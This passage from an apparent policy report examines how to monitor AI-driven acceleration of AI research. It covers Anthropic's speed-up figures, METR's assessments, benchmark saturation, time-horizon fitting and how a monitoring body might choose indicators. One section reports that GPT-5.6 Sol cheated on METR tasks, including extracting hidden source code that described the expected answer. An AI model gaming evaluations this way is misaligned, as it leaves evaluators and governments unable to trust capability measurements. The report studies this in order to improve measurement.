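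Anthropic's figures on speed are harder to reconcile. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has defined its threshold for automated research as two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. But the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low,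 but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Other measures of the same company give very different impressions:

| Measure | Reading |
|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI |
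| Growth of scores on Anthropic's capability index, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| Share of research tasks that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 |

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to use the figure for code to estimate the effect on research. He argues that if each line of code is as good and as compact as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Only Claude has checked his mathematics, and others at METR disagree with him.

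According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the twelvefold estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up of people's work would double the overall pace if that work had taken about 55% of the time and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, had not changed. Staff may also be bad at estimating. METR (2026) considered an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. This counts against the workshop's decision to mark researchers' impressions as especially valuable, at least when those impressions are numbers. Engineers' descriptions of which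 jobs still need a person are probably more reliable than their numerical estimates of the speed-up.

In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

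### Why the figures can't be compared

Anthropic reports the share of research tasks that AI leads, OpenAI reports the length of tasks that AI can finish, and Google has reported that AI generates half of its new code. These measures can't be converted into one another. An AI system could lead a quarter of all research tasks without ever finishing one that takes days, or write half the code without leading any tasks.

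Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar measurements. Copying the index would not make their figures comparable, because each company would make its own list of tasks. Suppose two companies do the same research, and AI leads half of the engineering and nothing else at both. One divides its engineering into 60 tasks and the rest of its research into 40, so AI leads 30 of 100 tasks and the company reports 30%. The other divides the same engineering into 20 larger tasks and has the same 40 others, so AI leads 10 of 60 and the company reports 17%.

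Differing baselines also make companies hard to compare. Anthropic's threshold compares current progress with progress from 2018 to 2024, while OpenAI's threshold for "high" self-improvement ability compares the help researchers get from AI with their situation in 2024. A company that already used a lot of AI in its baseline period would report a smaller increase than one that started later, even if both reached the same level of automation.

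### What an outside check takes

To get comparable figures, a monitoring body would need to use one task list and one set of definitions for all companies, and to draw its own sample of tasks from their records. People could then rate part of the sample without seeing an AI judge's ratings. If their ratings matched the judge's, the AI could rate the rest, which would keep the cost down. No company appears to have opened its task records to such a check.

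The closest thing is an outside check on speed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The assessment took roughly half a person-year, so a public body checking five companies twice a year would need a little over five full-time staff, if the companies cooperated as much as Anthropic did.

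Even with that access, METR could not estimate the speedup precisely. Its overall judgement was that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate from the capability index was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and the baseline period may have been unusually slow, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* notes.

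Access to unreleased models changed what the data seemed to show. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but not once internal models are included. Toner and colleagues marked the gap between internal and public models as feasible to collect but not as especially valuable. Given this case, a monitoring body might reasonably give it higher priority.

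### The case for confidential reporting

Readers cannot check the assessment because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the gaps. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. But in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster too.

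McCandlish's objection to publishing the evidence is reasonable, but it is much weaker against sharing that evidence confidentially with a government. The public read in the August Risk Report that the speed-up was below two, while METR, which had confidential access, could see that Anthropic thought it might be higher. A minister whose decision depended on whether the speed-up had reached two would have wanted that confidential information.

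Toner and colleagues describe two levels of reporting: detailed reports for the government and general ones for the public. In the United States, this could begin with the voluntary partnerships that a federal AI centre already has with companies, though they also mention compulsory powers. They suggest protecting employees who report dangerous activities that break no law. But some participants with government experience said that companies already share a good deal informally, and that a strict reporting duty could leave lawyers deciding what companies tell the government. It might also write into law a list of indicators that soon becomes outdated. This is a reason for a small body to ask companies first and reserve legal compulsion for the few figures they refuse to give.

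The industry-wide totals that Chan and colleagues suggest would protect individual companies, unless only two report, in which case each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. Totals can also hide the development that matters most. If AI leads 10% of research at each of five equally large companies and that share then jumps to 60% at one of them, the average rises only to 20%. The government would therefore need each company's figure even if it published only the total.

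The monitoring body would also need a way to verify companies' figures. Chan and colleagues worry that companies may understate automation for fear of government intervention, while Toner and colleagues note that companies may select what they share to attract investors. Anthropic may have felt both pressures in 2026, when its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down and the company was preparing to go public. Outsiders can't tell which pressure is stronger, so the body can't simply adjust the figures up or down. It could instead ask for the accounts behind the capital share, or for a random sample of blocked agent actions, and calculate a few of the figures itself.

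## How long an indicator stays useful: benchmarks, time horizons and combined indices

A monitoring body can read public benchmark scores without access to a company's records. But most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release (Ho, Denain and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). Before paying for a benchmark, a monitoring body should ask how long it is likely to stay useful and what it will cost to maintain.

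### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps almost entirely unpublished. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

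Some of this rise may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If all 19 had caused the grader to reject correct answers, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the original set. The 38% and the 97.6% are therefore on different scales, and a chart that joins them probably exaggerates the improvement.

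Leaked problems could also have inflated the scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could easily be chance.

Epoch AI already has a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove them in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem, so testing one model can cost up to $20,400. Astra scored 3%. Nobody has to write an answer key, which removes one source of error, though someone could still translate a conjecture into Lean incorrectly. The risk for a buyer is that models may score near zero for a long time. Such scores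 would distinguish between models as poorly as scores near 100%, and an expected result carries little information, as METR's pilot study showed.

### What makes tests saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. They measured this by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the gap that chance could produce:

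R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions to calculate the noise, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the five best models score between 88% and 92% on a 400-question test, this method treats the test as if it had 20 questions, which gives a standard error of 9.5 percentage points and an index of 0.84, or "high" saturation. Counting all 400 questions would give a standard error of 2.1 points and an index of 0.03, or "low" saturation.

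The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although most moved to a neighbouring one. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks saturate sooner than about how many have saturated.

Recent benchmarks were only somewhat less likely to be saturated than old ones. Of those released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, which is a reason to choose larger ones, though the formula partly guarantees this result by assigning less noise to larger tests. Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer.

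Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping a benchmark's questions private doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Privacy is also meant to make high scores believable.

A saturated test can still be useful. If it measures a well-defined skill and the best models have mastered that skill, a monitoring body can stop running it on the newest models and use it to find out when cheaper or freely downloadable models catch up.

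### Problems that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, stopped being useful for tracking progress before scores reached 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Akhtar and colleagues note that some of the tests were too narrow and others too wide. A narrow test accepts only one way of writing the repair, while a wide one checks for behaviour that the task didn't specify.

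The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the whole set. If a model can pass them only by luck or memory, a model that relies on neither can score about 84% at most. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the benchmark may have had only three points of room left, rather than the apparent 19.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score well above 84% might reflect memorised solutions. OpenAI audited only problems that models tended to fail, so the share of faulty problems among the other 362 is unknown. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark and has an interest in which tests people use, but Epoch AI independently rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

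### How METR fits a time horizon

A time horizon has no maximum score, so it might seem safe from saturation. To turn a model's results on the 228 tasks in its current suite into a time horizon, METR (2026) fits a curve that links success to task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%. Setting *h* to 12 hours and β to 0.6 roughly reproduces the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With these values, the model should succeed on 98% of one-minute tasks, 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, and its 80% time horizon is about 70 minutes.

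A 12-hour horizon describes how much human work a task contains. METR (2026) tries to correct the common misreading that a system with this horizon can work alone for 12 hours.

### Why the scale runs out at 16 hours

Fitting the curve requires tasks that a model often fails, and the suite has few of those left for the strongest models. METR (2026) reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and that it has human timings for just five of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates, and one in five such estimates is probably wrong by more than a factor of four. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

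With so little data at the long end, results on very short tasks can shift the horizon. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on short tasks had made the original fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

A few tasks can have a similar effect. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model did very well on a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. Most of the changes METR tried shifted its estimates by less than the margin of error, which for recent models is often a factor of two in either direction.

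METR released the suite in January 2026 and described it as "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February (METR, 2026). In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such runs:

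| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low. Discarding the runs avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the answer without doing the work.

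METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. A government that had paid for the test would have learned something worrying about the model's behaviour, but very little about whether progress had sped up.

### Longer tasks and a different ruler

METR has since extended its suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the version released in November 2026 adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. On tasks that a computer can check, progress remained exponential. In the title of METR's own account, Kinniment, Shetty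 and colleagues (2026) state that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

Even with longer tasks, equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

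The uneven scale affects any estimate of the speed of progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a time horizon of about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour, so much of the rise between them fell within the easy stretch of the scale. Some of the rapid growth measured from 2024 may reflect this unevenness.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Software called a harness passes each game to the model and manages what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

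GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

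News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admits that it made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol. Two months before Astra's score, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how much Sol improved when it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations.

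A body that wants to track a trend should keep the harness fixed, while one that wants to know what the public can already do with a model should use the best setup available. Testing a model both ways would cost about $45,000 at Astra's prices.

### Joining many tests into one scale

Since individual tests saturate, Epoch AI combines them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which gives each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores:

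score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

Models that take both an old test and a new one link the two tests. In the following example, the capability estimates come from Ho and colleagues, but the two tests are invented, each with a slope of 4. GPT-4 takes only the old test, GPT-5 takes only the new one, and o1-mini takes both.

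| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50% | – |
| o1-mini | 90% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | – | 73% |

Solving the formula for each score gives distances on the common scale. GPT-4 is level with the old test, and o1-mini is 0.56 above it. The new test is 0.24 above o1-mini, and GPT-5 is 0.25 above the new test. GPT-5 is therefore 1.05 above GPT-4. The two models were never given the same test, so this gap can be calculated only because o1-mini was given both.

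The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark combinations were missing. Epoch AI publishes the index on a rescaled version of this scale. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the index's latest reading for a frontier model, which is 167 for Astra, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

### What one number hides

Two models can have the same index score but very different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse than predicted on a test of recognising places from images. A body that wants to know whether AI will automate AI research probably cares more about the first skill than the second, and an improvement in coding alone could make little difference to the index. Such a body should therefore keep the separate scores, or build a version of the index only from tests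 of AI research skills.

The choice of tests also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, even though the data haven't changed. The difficulty of new tests is hard to estimate because few models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overstate that difficulty. Faults in the component tests also carry over into the index, as does any exaggeration caused by special harnesses.

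The index can extend a series that has reached its limit. Its predictions explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, while SWE-bench Verified alone predicted them worse than a simple average would. But using the index to estimate horizons beyond 16 hours assumes that the relationship still holds where METR can't check it.

Naam argues that such extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a serious warning against treating tests as equivalent to real work, which is messier. However, Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because it hasn't released comparable figures, and METR's own investigation found a marked speed-up at Anthropic.

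Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. When there was no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

An alarm with this many false alarms could still be valuable. If it detected 90% of fast futures in the worked budget, its decision value would be 3.2, compared with 4.6 for indicator A, which had the same detection rate but only 20% false alarms. In practice the alarm would probably be less valuable than that, because progress on tests can speed up without fast automation of research.

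### A doubling time that moved from 8 months to 4.7

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but that it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

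The revision matters for planning because, over two years, a one-hour time horizon would grow to eight hours with a doubling time of 8 months, but to about 34 hours with a doubling time of 4.7 months.

A single model can cause a revision of this size. Suppose five models appear four months apart and lie exactly on a trend that doubles every 8 months. A sixth appears two months after the fifth and can handle tasks 3.4 times as long as the trend predicts. An ordinary straight-line fit through all six gives a doubling time of 5.4 months. The fitted line is the same whether the sixth model is the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

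AISI also had a second kind of evidence, because it runs simulated attacks on whole networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and a previously unsolved attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. These results support the view that the newer models really are better, but a test with two scenarios may not stay useful for long either.

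A measured trend can also change when the models stay the same. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change mainly to the new mix of tasks, which lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. A monitoring body should therefore publish a range of doubling times, with the models and test version used for each.

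### Purchase, upkeep and service life

A single price is a poor guide to what an indicator costs. A fairer comparison spreads the purchase price over the indicator's service life and adds its upkeep:

yearly cost = purchase price / service life in years + yearly upkeep

A test that costs more to build and maintain can still cost less per year overall if it stays useful for longer. For example, a hypothetical test that costs 200 to build and 40 a year to maintain, and lasts one year, costs 240 a year. One that costs 450 to build and 60 a year to maintain, but lasts three years, costs 210 a year.

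Upkeep can be a large part of the total work. For its January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found faults in two problems the same month. It regraded old answers to one, and for the other it had to rerun every model that had scored above 10%.

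A rough estimate of service life is possible for a time horizon:

remaining life = doubling time × log₂(highest reliable horizon / current horizon)

METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, about 1.6 doublings below the 16-hour limit. The suite would have lasted another 311 days at the 196-day doubling time METR found for the whole period since 2019, or 141 days at the 89-day doubling time it found for the period since 2024. METR first published a horizon for Opus 4.5 on December 19, 2025, and added its warning about the 16-hour limit 140 days later. The close match is partly luck, but the shorter doubling time was clearly the better guide.

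The formula also shows that adding longer tasks gains little time for the work required. Doubling the limit from 16 hours to 32 keeps the indicator useful for only one more doubling time, which is three to seven months on METR's estimates. Longer tasks also take more work to time. Ten 16-hour tasks, each completed by three people, take 480 hours of skilled work. If horizons double every four months, ten tasks of the same relative difficulty a year later will take 3,840 hours. This workload helps explain why METR relies on estimates for most of its long tasks.

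A monitoring body should commission a replacement before the old test is exhausted, because the Epoch index and any comparison of trends need models that have been tested on both. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. For a time horizon, the body could commission new tasks when the best model is two doublings below the longest horizon the current tasks can measure. If the doubling time is four months, that leaves eight months to build the tasks, time people on them and test models on both the old and new versions.

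## Re-ranking when the path of AI progress is uncertain

The decision values in the worked budget all assumed a 20% chance of fast automation of AI research. If the government revises that estimate, the ranking changes, and a test can lose its value to a monitoring body even though every indicator is as accurate as before.

The table shows the values recalculated for three beliefs. The costs, the budget of 3 and the accuracy of each indicator are the same as in the worked budget.

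| Purchase | Cost | Value at a 5% chance | Value at 20% | Value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.15 | 4.60 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2.06 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 2 | 2.70 | 4.36 | 0 |

At a 5% chance of fast progress, the government waits unless it sees an alarm, because waiting has an expected loss of 5 and preparing still has a loss of 10. Of 1,000 futures, 50 are now fast. B raises an alarm in 35 of them and in 95 of the 950 slow ones, so the government prepares 130 times, for a loss of 1,300. It fails to prepare in the other 15 fast futures, which adds a loss of 1,500. The average loss is 2.8 per future instead of 5, a reduction of 2.2. C is now valuable too, because the government is waiting by default and an alarm from C can lead it to prepare. When the government was preparing by default, the absence of an alarm from C wasn't enough to change its decision.

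If the chance of fast automation starts at 50%, the government prepares whatever any of these purchases shows. Even if A raised no alarm, the chance would be 11%, slightly above the 10% threshold for preparing. Buying both A and B could change the decision, because if neither raised an alarm, the chance would fall to 4% and the government would wait. This makes the pair worth 2.25, but buying both costs 4.

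For a body with a budget of 3, the decision is settled until a better indicator is available, so it should spend its money on indicators for the next decision. A government that has decided to prepare may want to know whether oversight inside companies is keeping up. The catch rate for staged sabotage is weak evidence about the chance of fast automation, but it could now be worth more than A, B or C.

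A single reading can change the ranking. Suppose the government initially puts the chance at 20%, buys A, and faces the same choice next year with the same costs. If A raises an alarm, the chance rises to 53%, and none of the three indicators is worth buying alone. If it does not, the chance falls to 3%, and C, which was worth nothing a year earlier, becomes the best single purchase. C is then worth 1.17, compared with 0.94 for B and 0.52 for a new test as accurate as A.

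### Choosing when advisers disagree about the odds

Advisers may disagree for years about the chance of fast automation, so a monitoring body may prefer a purchase that none of them would consider a bad mistake. Under the minimax regret rule, the body calculates each purchase's regret under each adviser's belief. Regret is the value of the best affordable purchase minus the value of the purchase being considered. The body then picks the purchase whose largest regret is smallest.

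| Purchase | Regret at 5% | Regret at 20% | Regret at 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.50 | 2.80 | 0 | 2.80 |
| C | 0.64 | 4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |

The rule picks B and C because the pair is never much worse than the best option under any of the advisers' beliefs. But the result depends heavily on whose beliefs are included, so whoever chooses the advisers can change it. If a fourth adviser puts the chance at 30%, A is worth 2.90 to that adviser and the pair is worth 2.12. The pair's largest regret then rises to 0.78, above A's 0.55, and the rule picks A.

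A simpler approach is to average the advisers' beliefs. The mean of 5%, 20% and 50% is 25%. At that probability, A is worth 3.75 and the pair 3.24, so averaging picks A, whereas minimax regret picked the pair. An official who finds the three advisers equally credible should average, because expected losses depend only on the mean. Minimax regret makes more sense for a body that can't justify any particular weights, or that has to serve ministers with different views.

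Rank stability is a check on either method. The body draws many plausible beliefs, finds the best affordable set for each and counts how often every indicator is in it. If all beliefs between 5% and 30% are equally plausible, the results are:

| Budget | A is in the best set | B is in the best set | C is in the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 42% | 42% |
| 4 | 81% | 34% | 85% |

With a budget of 3, the choice is unstable because the pair is best below about 15% and A is best above that. With a budget of 4, C is the safest choice, even though it has no value on its own across almost half of this range. It uses little of the budget, rarely raises a false alarm, and detects futures with fast progress that A misses.

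The counts don't measure how much a body would lose by choosing the wrong option. Near 15%, A and the pair are practically tied, so the loss would be almost nothing. A real check should also vary the detection and false-alarm rates, because the body will be unsure of those too.

### Rating indicators against scenarios

Intelligence analysts have a method that uses words instead of probabilities. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson included the Indicators Validator in their handbook of analytic techniques, and a set of training slides, Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), explains the steps:

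1. Write mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a grid.
2. Brainstorm indicators for each scenario and list them down the side.
3. Rate each indicator in each scenario as highly likely to appear (HL), likely (L), possible (C, for "could"), unlikely (U) or highly unlikely (HU).
4. Move the indicators that best separate the scenarios to the top, and check that each scenario has enough of them.
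5. Drop the indicators with few "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" ratings.
6. Track the rest and keep looking for new ones.

The purpose is to remove indicators that fit several futures. For example, one Pherson Associates list of signs that a single gang dominates a district includes a fall in gang violence, but better policing could also cause that. Reports that all the merchants are paying protection money to the same gang would be much harder to explain any other way.

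The following grid applies the method to AI research in 2028. The scenarios and ratings are invented.

| Indicator | AI does most research, progress speeds up | AI does most research, progress keeps its pace | People still do most research | Number of U and HU ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gains in capability double | HL | U | HU | 2 |
| AI leads most research tasks at a top company | HL | HL | U | 1 |
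| New models break benchmark records | HL | HL | L | 0 |
| All top companies stop training new models | HU | HU | HU | 3 |

Benchmark records are the first indicator to drop. The share of tasks that AI leads could show whether people still do most of the research, but not whether progress is speeding up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review by the research organisation RAND, says that companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace, which is a reason to take the middle scenario seriously.

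The last row shows a weakness in step 5. A halt to all training has the most "unlikely" ratings, so step 5 keeps it, but it is equally improbable in every scenario and would not help distinguish between them. A body should also require that an indicator be likely in at least one scenario.

The method also does not account for cost or the probability of each scenario, and two analysts may mean different things by "likely". There is little evidence that it works. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that American agencies strongly promote techniques of this kind but have made little effort to assess them. RAND's own pilot assessment reached no firm conclusion. Spending an afternoon rating indicators this way is probably worthwhile, to filter them before anyone estimates detection rates.

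### Paying to try untested indicators

All of these methods rank indicators that the body already knows something about. To find better indicators, it has to spend money on some that may turn out to be useless.

Statisticians study this choice as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler must divide a stake between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. If the payouts never change, the gambler can experiment less as evidence builds up. But if they drift, old evidence becomes less reliable, and the gambler has to keep trying other machines throughout the game.

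Indicators of AI progress can become more or less useful as models improve. Good tests saturate, while a test that every model fails this year may become the most informative one next year. A monitoring body should therefore retry some of the indicators it has rejected, as well as trying new ones.

In the worked budget, with a 20% chance of fast automation, buying B and C instead of A gives up 0.24 in value but leaves one unit, enough to try a new indicator, D, for a year. Suppose D has a one-in-four chance of proving as accurate as A at a third of the cost, with errors independent of the other indicators' errors. If it does, B, C and D together will be worth 5.37 a year, 0.77 more than A. On average, the trial then makes up for the 0.24 given up if D stays useful for about 15 months afterward.

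If A saturates at the end of the trial year, the body will have only B and C left, so a successful D would add about 1.02 a year. That would make up for the resources used in the trial in slightly less than a year. But D may saturate quickly too, so rapid change favours trials that need few resources and test indicators that are likely to last.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra said she would prefer to know the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, rather than the share of code AI writes, which companies like to announce. People have little part in either writing or reviewing those changes. She would also track how much decision-making authority companies give AI in practice.

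Cotra argues that the need to experiment is a reason to publish such figures. The indicators worth tracking are still changing, and she doubts that a small agency short of technical staff could interpret them quickly enough alone. This is a disadvantage of the confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues propose. A body could reduce it by publishing its definitions and methods of analysis, even where it must keep a company's figures secret.

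### When to re-rank

A body can review its list of indicators on fixed dates or in response to events. Fixed dates are simple to plan but easy to miss. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, announced a tentative plan for quarterly forecasts in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It did not publish the second-quarter update until August because it had been busy with other publications.

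Even a yearly review may be too slow. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* described the best models as performing well below expert level on FrontierMath. By September, Epoch AI had declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated.

A trigger responds faster, and in a simple case the body can calculate it in advance. In the worked budget, the best purchase changes when the chance of fast automation passes 15%, and above 47% no affordable indicator has any value. A body that starts at 20% should review its list if its estimate falls below 15% or rises above 47%. If the estimate moves between those points, the value of A changes but the decision to buy it does not.

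The RAND review proposes a different kind of trigger. Governments would revise the assumptions behind their long-timeline scenarios if AI could complete several-week software projects without help, or if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research. Yet the review warns against using indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. It describes indicators as useful for structuring assessment without committing governments to a particular response.

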